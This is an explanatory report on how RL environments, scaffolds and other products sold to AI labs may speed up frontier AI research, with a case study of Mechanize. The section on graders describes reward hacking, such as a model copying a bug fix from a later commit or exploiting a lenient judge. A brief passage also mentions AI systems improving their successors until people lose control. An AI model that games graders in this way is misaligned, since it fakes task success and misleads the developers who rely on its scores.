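# Which AI products speed up frontier AI research, whatever their makers intend

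## How a product can change the pace of AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies, known as leading labs, train the most capable general AI models. An industry of suppliers has grown up around them, selling simulated workplaces in which a model practises programming or office tasks, software that lets a model act as an agent and work through a long job step by step, and tools that take over part of a researcher's work. A leading lab can use many of these products to build a stronger model sooner, whether or not the seller intended that. Many other companies use similar technology for things like making pictures or songs, and have little effect on how fast the best models improve.

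The difference became a matter of open argument in April 2025, when Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the research institute Epoch AI, launched a startup called Mechanize that aimed at the full automation of work. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that social media users attacked the venture and questioned Epoch AI's integrity. The news also unsettled people who were starting AI companies in the hope of making AI safer. One of them took the matter to LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about risks from AI goes on. Jacques Thibodeau (2025), in *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, asked which products were likely to do more harm than good "no matter what". He posted it on 18 April under his forum name, jacquesthibs, and suggested three candidates himself:

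- environments for training models by trial and error,
- companies that build scaffolds, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps,
- evaluations of automated AI R&D, meaning test tasks that measure how well a model can do AI research.

Thibodeau had a stake in the answer because his organisation, Coordinal Research, was trying to automate safety research. He complained that the advice he got kept changing. People told founders like him that an evaluation company does work the labs would otherwise have to do themselves, and that automated research is just capabilities work under another name.

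Other commenters treated the reply from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as the main one. He thought almost all startups were "really great", and that the very small set of harmful ones usually became harmful by betting on the creation of very powerful AI or by accelerating AI-driven R&D. In his view, people worried about AI keep founding such companies because they expect these technologies and most investors don't, so their knowledge is worth the most money there. His answer is a judgement in a comment thread, without measurements to support it. But it sorts companies by what their products do, which an outsider can check. Applying it requires knowing at which stages of making a model an outside product can be used.

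### How a frontier model is made

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. In doing so, it picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and much else. At this stage, it continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks.

Developers then collect good answers, or records of a job done well from start to finish, and train the model to imitate them. This is called supervised fine-tuning.

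In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model works in an RL environment, such as a code repository with a bug, where the grader runs the software's tests, or a copy of a holiday-rental website, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter, trace the current wave of RL to OpenAI's o1, a model trained on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. Labs have since moved to a much wider range of tasks.

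The stages overlap in practice, because a lab can take the successful attempts from an RL environment and use them as examples for imitation. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing labs (developers some months behind the best) tend to use environments this way, because a large RL system is hard to get running and examples are easy to add to the training data.

All of this is the visible part of AI R&D, which *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) defines as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. The report came out of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, with people from the labs, government and academia. It divides the work roughly between research scientists and research engineers. The scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments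 and decide which ideas deserve computing time. The engineers write the code, monitor the runs, fix bugs, and build datasets and environments.

Besides labour, AI research requires compute (time on specialised chips), training material and experiments. Experiments are necessary because nobody can tell from theory alone which change to a training method will help, and each trial takes compute and days of waiting. Of the expenses with public figures, compute is by far the largest. Barber and Denain cite a projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2026. According to a September 2025 press report, Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year.

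### Five channels of acceleration

A product accelerates AI research if developers reach a given level of frontier capability earlier than they would have without it. Nobody can observe when they would have reached that level without the product. A product can change the date in at least five ways.

The most direct way a product can speed up AI research is by improving the material a lab trains on. For example, a vendor might sell a lab a thousand well-made bug-fixing tasks set in realistic code repositories, and after training on them, the lab's next model can fix bugs that the last one could not. Such training environments take up a small share of a lab's budget, but they matter more than that share suggests. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of one task at $200 to $2,000, while Mechanize estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during RL. A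 bad task therefore wastes compute as well as its purchase price, and a supplier of good tasks raises the return on compute that the lab was going to pay for anyway.

Products can also make researchers more productive. A coding assistant that writes and debugs experiment scripts lets an engineer run more experiments in a week. One successful researcher at the 2025 workshop said that on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. The choice of task matters, and Toner and colleagues also point to a study in which AI tools slowed developers down.

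Even a real gain on one kind of task shrinks when it passes through the whole research process. Computer scientists know the rule as Amdahl's law. If coding takes up a fraction *p* of a project's time and a tool makes coding *s* times faster, the project as a whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose, for illustration, that coding takes 40% of the time on a research project. (Toner and colleagues note that there is little data on how AI research time divides up.) A tool that doubles the speed of coding would make the whole project run 1.25 times as fast. Even if the tool made coding instantaneous, the project would run only about 1.7 times as fast, because people would still spend time waiting for compute and thinking about results. So a tool that helps with several steps, including the choice of what to try, could matter much more than a very good tool for one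 step.

A scaffold lets a model do more without changing the model itself. For example, a model that writes decent code but cannot run it will finish jobs it used to leave unfinished if it has a terminal, a file for notes, and a loop that feeds error messages back to it. This makes a capability available sooner if the model is already among the best and nobody had got that performance out of it before. A scaffold can also speed up research through the other channels, since a model that finishes more jobs is a better research assistant and produces more successful attempts for a lab to train on.

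Money is a real channel, but it is the least specific of the five because it hardly distinguishes one company from another except by size. An app built on a lab's model pays the lab for every use, and the lab can spend what is left after running costs on chips and staff. A popular app may also draw investors into the sector. Thibodeau had heard people object to every AI startup on these grounds, and Habryka granted that investment effects might make even AI art companies harmful on balance. An app that paid OpenAI $10 million a year would cover about a two-thousandth of that $19 billion compute bill, even if every dollar went to research. Only a very large customer, or one that prompts a lot of new investment, speeds up research much this way.

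The last way a product can change the pace of research is by spreading methods to rivals. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* lists products, hires, conversations at parties, and hacking among the ways advances travel between AI companies. Suppliers may be another, since a supplier can learn from one customer what a good training task looks like and then offer the improved version to the next. Labs seem to take this risk seriously. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* recounts that after Meta bought into Scale AI, a large seller of training data, other labs cut back their orders so that Meta would not see which data they wanted most.

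Some companies make a business of spreading methods. Johannes Hagemann of Prime Intellect, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, said his company offers startups and newer labs the infrastructure that is "currently locked behind the walls of the big labs". Helping a trailing lab catch up advances the frontier only if the leaders speed up in response or the newcomer overtakes them. Catching up can also take a long time, even when everyone knows what to do. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* estimated that Anthropic needed a year and a half to match OpenAI's early chatbots and that Google had not matched them after two years. This is one person's reading of the release dates, but it suggests that a rival needs more than the method to catch up.

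### Intent, use and effect

Arguments about particular companies often go wrong because people don't distinguish between what the maker wants, what buyers do with the product, and what difference the product makes in the end.

In a comment about whether to tell a frontier lab what he was building, Thibodeau asked, "How can we be sure this just leads to differentially accelerating alignment?" He meant speeding up safety research more than capabilities research. He could not be sure, because a system that plans experiments, writes the code and reports the results will do so whether the question is about safety or about making training cheaper. Labs had already used his earlier work. Coordinal's page on Manifund, a site where projects raise charitable funding, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the users of a dataset of alignment papers he created. That may well be a good thing, but the labs decided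 how to use the dataset.

Sellers often cannot find out how labs use their products. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard to answer" whether customers used his environments for RL or to generate examples for imitation. A vendor in that position can hope that its safety-related tasks make models more honest, but it has little way to check whether the lab used them for that or for general training.

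Anthropic is the example people raise most often. *AI Safety Needs Startups*, a 2026 post in favour of founding such companies, concedes that Anthropic began explicitly as a safety company and is now clearly accelerating frontier AI. It also credits Anthropic with using its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The founders' intent therefore had consequences, but it didn't prevent the acceleration.

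In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, another LessWrong post, a critic predicted that young people whom the field encourages to start safety organisations will by default end up making "vaguely safety-adjacent RL environments that get sold to big labs". The post's author replied that he knew of only two such companies to come out of the safety community, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with roughly 150 organisations that promote safety. The critic answered that environments had only just become lucrative, so a low count was to be expected. Both points are fair, and until the market is older the count is weak evidence of how common this drift is. Intent still matters, because a founder who cares can refuse to sell to labs or can build the next version for hospitals. These are decisions about use, which outsiders can observe, unlike motives.

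Use still isn't effect. Suppose a lab buys a set of tasks and its model improves. Had the vendor never existed, the lab might have bought similar tasks from a competitor or put its own engineers on the job. Replacement is the share of a product's effect that rivals or the labs themselves would have supplied anyway, and only the remainder counts as acceleration. If a vendor delivers in January what the lab's own team would have finished in March, it has brought that skill forward by two months at most. (It has also left the team free for other work, which belongs in the sum and is easy to forget.)

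There is decent evidence that replacement is substantial for training environments. Barber and Denain found many startups in the market, older data companies moving into it, and labs building more environments in-house than before. At the 2025 workshop, an employee of a frontier company said he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand RL environments, far more than he could have made by himself.

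There is also evidence that replacement is incomplete. Barber and Denain's interviewees agreed that the hard part is maintaining quality while producing more tasks, and one founder said that this alone limited his revenue. If good tasks are scarce, a lab that loses a good supplier cannot easily find another. Prices are harder to interpret. An exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one, which could mean that labs value keeping a task set from their rivals, but could equally mean that the vendor is charging for the four or five sales it gives up.

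A product is frontier-relevant if its output can enter a leading lab's training or research and improve its best models. The coding tasks meet this definition, but a song generator generally does not. The term describes a possible use rather than an effect, so a frontier-relevant product may accelerate nothing, for instance because three competitors sell the same thing. A product is dual use if people can use it both for its maker's intended purpose and for making frontier models more capable. Thibodeau's research system is dual use. So is a set of test tasks meant to warn the public that models are getting good at AI research, because models can also be trained on tasks that come with a grader. Mechanize's environments are frontier-relevant but not dual use in this sense, because their purpose is to make models more capable.

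### Whether acceleration is bad

Under any of these definitions, acceleration may or may not be harmful, and people who agree on every fact about a product can still disagree about whether it is. Toner and colleagues describe two worries about automating AI research. One is that humans would understand and control less of the process. The other is that everyone from company staff to legislators would have less time to notice new dangers and respond. In the most extreme scenario, AI systems improve their successors faster and faster until people lose control of them. The workshop's participants differed widely on how likely that is, but they broadly agreed that it is possible and warrants preparation now.

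Some people, by contrast, want the benefits sooner. Mechanize's founders welcome the automation of work for the wealth they expect it to create. Others accept the danger but think some acceleration is worth the risk. Thibodeau asked whether a startup would still count as harmful if it brought powerful AI slightly closer but solved core problems in keeping it under control, and nobody in the thread settled the question. For anyone who expects AI progress to level off before it matches human researchers, a few months either way may not matter much.

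New data may not settle the disagreement between people who expect rapid progress and people who expect a plateau. Toner and colleagues found that each side had a ready explanation for evidence that seemed to count against it. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, people who expected a plateau could see a limit on general intelligence, while people who expected rapid progress could see a fault in the software around the model that somebody would soon fix.

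## What training in simulated work does to a model

How much a leading lab gains from an RL environment depends on how well the model learns the work it practises there, and on whether it gets better at anything else. Training on bug-fixing tasks might only make the model better at fixing bugs. But if the gains transfer, meaning that the model also improves on tasks unlike the ones it trained on, the training raises its general capability, which may include the ability to do AI research.

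### One coding task, step by step

Barber and Denain define an environment as the set of actions a model can take plus the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A task adds a prompt and a grader. A coding environment often holds a single task, because another repository is easy to set up, while an imitation of a spreadsheet program may hold hundreds.

Suppose a user reports that a date-handling library gets leap years wrong, and a programmer later fixes the bug. The environment contains the library's code at the commit (a saved version in the project's history) just before the fix, so every attempt starts from the same code. The prompt is the text of the bug report.

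In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) gave their model a terminal for such tasks. It could run ordinary shell commands, search for files and open them, replace a range of lines, and submit its work. The model read the output of each command before choosing the next. It might find the function that counts days, change a line, run the code, read the error message and try again. One complete attempt, or rollout, could take dozens of steps. When the model submitted its work, the grader ran tests on the changed code. The score was 1 if the code passed and 0 if it didn't, minus a penalty for attempts that ran too long.

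The tests usually come from the programmer who fixed the bug. SemiAnalysis describes an automated pipeline that turned such fixes into tasks for SWE-rebench, a public dataset. A language model works out how to install each project, and the pipeline runs the tests with and without the programmer's fix. At least one test must fail on the old code, every failing test must pass with the fix, and tests that passed before must still pass. Around 450,000 proposed code changes yielded 21,336 tasks.

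Golubev and colleagues then threw out about two thirds of those. Some had tests that gave different results across 50 runs, and others could only be solved by guessing the exact name the original programmer had chosen. Since real bug fixes yield so few tasks, developers also make tasks by planting errors in working code and keeping the ones that break an existing test.

### Scoring attempts against each other

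A single score says little about how to change the model, since a zero could come from a poor attempt at an easy task or a decent attempt at a very hard one. Many developers therefore have the model attempt each task several times and compare each attempt with the group's average. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, defines the "advantage" of attempt *i* as its score minus the average score of the group:

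*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − mean(*R*)

Say the model makes eight attempts at the leap-year bug and two of them pass. The average score is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has −0.25. Training then makes what the model wrote in the two successes more likely and what it wrote in the six failures less likely. A cap limits the size of each update.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, each score equals the average (0 or 1), so every advantage is 0. The model then learns nothing from the task, though the lab has still paid for eight attempts.

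Some versions of the method also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example, that is about 0.43, so +0.75 and −0.25 become +1.73 and −0.58. If only one attempt in eight succeeded, it would get +2.65. Golubev and colleagues scale this way. Pandya, Gupta and colleagues chose not to in *Echoverse*, a July 2026 Microsoft Research paper, because scaling gives extra weight to groups in which nearly every attempt had the same result, and those groups tend to come from the easiest tasks and the hopeless ones.

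This method is fairly crude because the same advantage applies to everything the model wrote in an attempt. Training therefore reinforces a pointless detour in a successful attempt and discourages a clever diagnosis in a failed one. Golubev and colleagues list this among the main unsolved problems. They also found that failures are worth keeping, including attempts that exceed the length limit, which are commonly discarded. In many of these the model is stuck repeating itself, and it doesn't learn to stop if training never penalises the repetition.

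### Why tasks must be hard but solvable

Group scoring explains much of what labs ask of their suppliers. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts has only about a 15% chance of containing a success. The chance rises to 73% with 64 attempts and 92% with 128. A lab can therefore train a model on very hard tasks, but doing so takes more compute.

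If a model's pass rate on a task is zero, another worry is that the task is impossible. One founder said he would trust such a task only if a person had solved it without seeing the answer. Some of these tasks are still worth having, because the model may be able to solve them after training on easier ones.

The published experiments use similar filters. DeepSeek kept a synthetic task only if its model solved it at least once in 100 tries. Pandya and colleagues had their starting model try each task four times and dropped the tasks it always or never solved. Later in training, Golubev and colleagues removed tasks the model had never solved and those it was already solving two thirds of the time.

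Difficulty therefore depends on the model as well as the task. Tasks that suit today's best model will often be too easy for its successor, so a supplier to the leading labs has to keep making harder ones and know what the best models can almost do. Tasks designed for a much weaker model are of little use for a leading lab's RL.

Tasks of the same difficulty can be useful for training both weaker and stronger models, however. DeepSeek tried 50 of its synthetic tasks on several models. On the first attempt, its own experimental model solved 12%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 34%, Gemini 3.0 Pro 51% and GPT-5 62%. So the leading models of late 2025 could still have learned something from tasks that a trailing developer generated automatically.

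### Graders that a model can fool

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important mark of quality in an environment. In a coding environment, a model might search the web for the published solution or, if the builder left the project's later history in place, look up the commit that contains the fix.

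Suppose seven honest attempts at the leap-year bug fail, and in the eighth the model copies the fix from a later commit. The copied attempt gets an advantage of +0.875 and each honest one gets −0.125. Training then makes copying more likely and honest debugging less likely, and more training on the same flawed task will strengthen the effect. Such a task is worse than one that teaches nothing. One founder said that checking a grader against such tricks takes "many many iterations", and cheating remained a top concern even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

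Graders and environments can also mark good work as wrong. Pandya and colleagues built working imitations of ten kinds of application, including email, online banking and a site for booking lodgings, and found that the environments caused many of the failures they first saw. On the lodging site, a faulty control for the number of guests prevented correct bookings from registering. Repairing it raised the share of affected bookings that could go through from 48% to 78%. In the chat application, the grader no longer matched the data and could grade only 34% of the tasks until a repair raised that to 99%. Human testers easily miss such faults, because a person may be able to set the number of guests when an AI agent cannot.

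Pandya and colleagues make their graders harder to fool by checking the application's database. A booking counts only if the right change appears there. The usual alternative on live websites is to have another model look at screenshots and judge whether the job got done. If that judge is lenient, the trained model learns to exploit whatever it overlooks.

A sound grader can still leave things out. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tests don't distinguish the better-engineered solutions from the many others that pass. Golubev and colleagues point out that an all-or-nothing score encourages a model to submit a fix "at any cost", when a user might prefer it to admit that it is stuck. *Scaling Environments and Verifiers for Software Engineering Agents*, a thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, found that even with strong environments and graders, reward hacking and code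 that is fast only on particular inputs persisted on the hardest coding tasks.

### How much a model improves at the work it practises

Golubev and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters. In their tests, it solved 11.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that people have checked.

Before RL, the team ran the model ten times on each training task, kept 6,548 successful attempts, and trained it to imitate them. That raised the score to 20.5%. RL with ten rollouts per task raised it to 35.7%, and a second stage with harder tasks and longer attempts raised it to 39.0%.

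The researchers also tested the model on newer problems from May and June, which were not in the training set, to check that it wasn't just recalling solutions it had seen. Its scores on these rose from 14.5% to 35.0% and from 14.6% to 31.7%. The second stage of RL made no clear difference here, as the model had already reached 36.5% and 31.2% after the first.

The model learned partly how to use the tools. At the start, its main problem was badly formatted commands, and the imitation phase was largely meant to fix that. It also became more consistent. The untrained model could solve 31.0% of the SWE-bench problems when given ten tries at each, so some of the gain came from solving reliably what it could already solve occasionally. But the trained model solved 58.4% with ten tries, so it also learned to solve problems that it couldn't solve in ten tries before training.

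Pandya and colleagues report a larger jump in Echoverse, but most of it came from copying a stronger model. They had GPT-5.4 work through the simulated applications, collected 21,009 successful attempts, and trained a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate them. The model's average score across fourteen tests rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4. When they then applied RL to the model in five of the applications, its score on 125 unseen tasks from those applications rose from 58.8% to 68.0%, or about a dozen more tasks solved. This gain is encouraging, but the sample is small.

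A leading lab has no stronger outside model to imitate. It can train on its own model's successes, as Golubev and colleagues did, or use RL. Trailing labs tend to use environments for imitation. They can record a stronger model working in an environment and train on the recordings, which may let them catch up without improving the best models.

### Whether the gains carry over to other work

Golubev and colleagues tested their model only on software problems, so their results don't show whether the gains transfer to other kinds of work. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that most open work in this area also trains on a single domain, usually code or maths, and reports gains in that domain.

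Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, did test for transfer. They trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to fix bugs, using real code changes from GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The model saw the bug report and the relevant files, then wrote the whole fix in one reply. The grader compared this fix with the programmer's, without running any tests, and scored their textual similarity from 0 to 1, or gave −1 if the format was wrong.

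(They also tried giving credit only for an exact match. Almost no attempt matched exactly, so the average score stayed near zero and the model improved much less, as one would expect when nearly every attempt in a group fails.)

They then tested the model on five other kinds of task. For comparison, they trained the same starting model to imitate worked solutions to the same sort of bugs, mixed with general coding and conversation data. The scores are percentages.

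| Kind of task | Before training | After RL on bug fixes | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a single function | 76.2 | 79.9 | 73.2 |
| Using software libraries (two versions of the test) | 28.4 and 29.1 | 28.4 and 29.1 | 25.7 and 24.3 |
| Working out a program's input | 60.5 | 71.6 | 68.4 |
| Working out a program's output | 61.9 | 75.5 | 75.1 |
| Maths, strict answer format | 63.2 | 73.7 | 54.0 |
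| Maths, lenient answer format | 70.9 | 73.7 | 71.7 |
| General knowledge and understanding | 86.5 | 86.8 | 85.3 |

According to the paper's abstract, performance improved on all five kinds of task, but the scores for using libraries didn't change and the score for general knowledge barely did. Most of the apparent gain in maths came from writing the answer in the required format, and with lenient marking it shrinks from 10.5 points to 2.8. The largest remaining gains are in working out what a program does, which is close to fixing bugs, and imitation did almost as well there. The experiment is therefore evidence of modest transfer to nearby skills. It also suggests that RL on a narrow set of tasks needn't damage a model's other abilities, whereas imitation lowered several scores.

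DeepSeek's report contains evidence in both directions. To get variety, DeepSeek had an AI agent build 1,827 small environments with 4,417 tasks. The agent gathered data on a subject such as travel, stored it in a database, and wrote a set of tools for querying it. It then wrote a simple task, a program that solved it and another that checked the answer, and made the task harder step by step. One task was to plan a three-day trip without repeating any city, hotel or restaurant, on a meal budget that depended on the price of the hotel. An itinerary that meets these conditions is easy to check but takes a lot of work to find.

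DeepSeek then ran RL on this wide range of synthetic tasks alone. The model improved substantially on three tests of tool use, although its training had not included those tests' environments or tools. A version given RL only on coding and search tasks did not improve on the same tests. DeepSeek had an interest in showing that its synthetic tasks were useful, but that interest less easily explains the negative result for code and search, since those tasks are also a large part of its own training.

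Xiaomi, another Chinese developer, reports the opposite for code. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), large-scale RL on coding tasks also improved the model's scores on other agent tasks, maths and general reasoning. The two companies used different models, tests and amounts of training, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Coding tasks might teach a model to work in steps, which would help most if it had little practice at doing so. Neither report tests this explanation.

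*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) offers indirect support for broad transfer. The support is indirect because the model learned to predict how an environment would respond to an agent's actions, not to act in one. RL on terminal sessions alone raised its score on terminals from 32.8 to 47.0. It also raised its scores on software engineering (52.0 to 63.5), search (20.2 to 32.0) and calls to other tools (53.5 to 58.5). The paper takes this as a sign that the model learned something general about how environments behave. However, the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, in a model with no earlier training in this kind of prediction, so some of the gains may come from learning what sort of answer was wanted.

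There is less evidence on maths. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other capabilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. These are remarks from people in the industry, not backed by measurements, but the labs' purchases are consistent with them. If practice at maths made models much better at office work, labs would have little reason to commission expensive imitations of business software. Labs may also buy these imitations because training directly on a valuable skill is quicker than waiting for transfer, even if transfer is fairly good.

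Gains from simulated work can also carry over only partly to the real version of the same activity. After imitating GPT-5.4 in the Echoverse applications, the small model gained 31 points on the simulated tests but only 3 to 8 points on two tests that use live websites, depending on the test and on whether the sites could block automated browsers. Pandya and colleagues expected a modest gain, because the live tests mostly involve looking things up on public sites, while their applications mostly involve taking actions after logging in. Practice that more closely matched the real site helped more. Adding an imitation code-hosting site to an earlier, smaller training set raised the score on the real GitHub from 58.5% to 63.4%.

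### More tasks or more kinds of task

A lab that already has ten thousand bug-fixing tasks may gain less from another thousand than from a hundred tasks of a new kind. Pandya and colleagues tested this for training by imitation, increasing the number of recorded attempts and the number of applications separately.

Increasing the number of recorded attempts in the same applications from 6,400 to 20,000 kept raising scores on simulated tests but made little difference on the live web. The score on one live test rose from 54.8% to 55.6%, and the score on the other fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. Adding more applications, however, kept improving both the simulated average and the score on the first of these live tests. The researchers conclude that a model can learn only a limited amount of transferable skill from each application, and soon learns all of it.

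*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found something similar with RL. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained either on 25,000 real programming-contest problems or on 20,000 synthetic problems spread over four environments. Training on the four environments used fewer problems but led to better results on maths that the model hadn't trained on, and a better chance of solving a coding problem within ten tries. These problems were synthetic as well as more varied, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

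The kind of variety also seems to matter, and realism may matter less than one would expect. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) tested how well models trained in different environments did in environments they had not seen. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, helped more in a simulated science world than training in a more realistic simulated household did. The paper recommends environments that give the model a lot of information to keep track of and require complex planning.

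Pandya and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion by comparing "shallow" and "deep" versions of the same websites. Tasks in the shallow versions were short and self-contained, while in the deep versions an early choice affected what the model could do later. On the real recipe site Allrecipes, the starting model scored 80%. Training on the shallow version lowered that to 75%, and training on the deep version raised it to 85%. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the score stayed at 48% after shallow training and rose to 65% after deep training. Each site had only a few dozen test tasks, so the drop on Allrecipes was about two tasks, and the 17-point gain on Hugging Face is better evidence.

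Training on a narrow set of tasks can also improve a model's performance on other tasks. Pandya and colleagues built a hundred web pages that each contained some form of date picker, the small calendar on which users choose a day. Practice on these pages raised the model's success rate with unfamiliar kinds of date picker from 34% to 54%. Its success rate with search filters, which it hadn't practised on, rose from 63% to 82%. The two tasks have much in common, since both involve turning a request into a series of precise clicks.

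These results suggest that a supplier who gives a lab a new kind of demanding task could contribute more to general capability than one who sells it more tasks of a kind it already has. The results come from models much weaker than the labs' own, so they may not extrapolate to those models.

### From small open models to the frontier

Most of these experiments used models much weaker than the best of their time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, according to DeepSeek's report, about twice the 72-billion-parameter model's final score. The studies of transfer often use even smaller models. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trains models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five simple environments, including a simulated shop and a game of crafting items in Minecraft.

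Training can improve weak models in easy ways that strong models no longer need. After Wei and colleagues trained a Llama model on bug fixes, the share of its edits that were correctly formatted rose from 12.2% to 95.6%. Its success rate at repairing bugs, when shown the right files, rose from 5.4% to 34.8%. But the untrained model already reached 16.6% when given 20 attempts at each problem, with badly formatted answers discarded. A leading lab can't gain much from this sort of improvement, because its models already follow formats well.

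A larger model knows more, so it might draw more general lessons from the same practice. But a frontier model that has already trained in thousands of environments may have little left to learn from one more. We can't tell from the small-model experiments which effect is stronger. They do establish that RL in simulated work can produce large gains in the trained domain, and that training in badly built environments wastes effort, which follows from how the scoring works.

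DeepSeek's model is the closest of these to the frontier. DeepSeek reports that it performs comparably to GPT-5 and that its post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. This is evidence that large-scale RL still improves a strong model, but not that outside suppliers are necessary, because DeepSeek assembled its tasks from public code and web data and generated many of them with its own models.

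The evidence about the leading labs is mostly second-hand. SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, which would mean that 18 months of progress came from later training alone. If that is right, RL and related methods have improved frontier models a great deal. But the claim covers everything OpenAI did after pretraining, including the problems it wrote itself and the compute it used.

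To measure one supplier's contribution, a lab would have to train the same model with and without that supplier's tasks, keeping everything else the same, and compare the results on unrelated work. The open experiments mostly compare a trained model with an untrained one, or one set of tasks with another. They don't measure what an extra thousand tasks would add to a leading lab's already large collection.

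## Mechanize: selling coding environments to the leading labs

Tamay Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize in San Francisco in April 2025, after all three had worked at Epoch AI. According to Mechanize's website, the company builds RL environments and sells them to "the leading AI labs". It doesn't train models and has no plans for a consumer product. So far its environments simulate software engineering, with tasks such as building a feature, reorganising a codebase or debugging an application.

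The founders have always said that they want to speed up automation. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), their launch statement, puts their market at around $18 trillion a year, the combined earnings of all workers in the United States. They wanted the abundance they expected from automation to arrive "as soon as possible". Besiroglu told an audience in San Francisco much the same, according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025). Their intent is clear, but it is much less clear whether such a small company has affected the timing.

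Mechanize had about 35 employees in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026). That April it had announced raising $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation. The investors therefore bought less than 2% of the company, so the valuation is a fairly weak guide to the company's worth.

Accounts of who invested differ. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) lists the former GitHub chief Nat Friedman, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, from the company news tracker Distill Intelligence, lists three others. Friedman was already a backer when Mechanize launched in 2025, so the press may have confused earlier investors with new ones. Mechanize doesn't name its customers on its website.

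In August 2026, Business Insider reported that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology. Google had completed the hiring by September, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Business Insider. Besiroglu and more than a dozen engineers now work at Google DeepMind. Mechanize has a new chief executive and expects to continue without its founding team.

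### The shortage the founders wanted to end

A few weeks after the launch, the founders explained their plan in *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). They wrote that coding models already beat most engineers at narrow tasks but still needed close supervision, and they blamed the training material. Developers had an enormous amount of free text for pretraining, but the internet holds no comparable record of how engineers do their jobs. They compared the situation to training GPT-4 on all the text that existed in 1980.

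Their remedy is to have a model first imitate professionals at work, so that it succeeds at least some of the time, and then practise in environments that capture more of what the job involves. They thought the environments of early 2025 were far too crude for this, and that practising in them was like learning software engineering without internet access or the ability to work with more than two people at once.

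Grading was also a problem, because tests don't show whether code will be easy to maintain, or whether the model understood a customer who only vaguely knew what they wanted. The founders argue that unless a grader can judge these things, nobody will know whether a model can replace engineers or only save them time.

They predicted that a lack of realistic environments would soon hold RL back, and said Mechanize's immediate goal was to "remove this bottleneck and accelerate progress toward a fully automated economy".

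Sellers of environments benefit from saying that good ones are scarce, but Barber and Denain's interviewees, including some on the buying side, said the same. Barber and Denain call creating environments a key bottleneck for scaling capabilities. The founders also admit that RL in 2025 mostly produced models that were good at the tasks they were trained on and not much else. They regard this as "a data problem, not an algorithms problem" and expect richer, more varied environments to fix it. In the experiments on small models, new kinds of task tended to help more than extra tasks of a familiar kind, which gives this view some support.

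### What a task costs and what it is worth

Barber and Denain report that software tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, though in rare cases an unusually complex one can cost $20,000. Labs buy tasks in bulk, and a contract often runs to six or seven figures per quarter.

Mechanize probably charges near the top of the usual range. The Next Web cites a report that one engineer at the company builds each task from idea to grading, which takes about a week. Most of that week goes into making the grader fair, consistent and hard to cheat. A software engineer in San Francisco costs several thousand dollars a week, so Mechanize would lose money on a $2,000 task unless it sold the task to several labs.

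The same report implies that Mechanize makes few tasks. If all 35 employees finished one every week, the company would produce fewer than 2,000 a year. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calculates that $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000 each. Mechanize is a tiny supplier by comparison, so if it matters, it is because its tasks are better than other people's.

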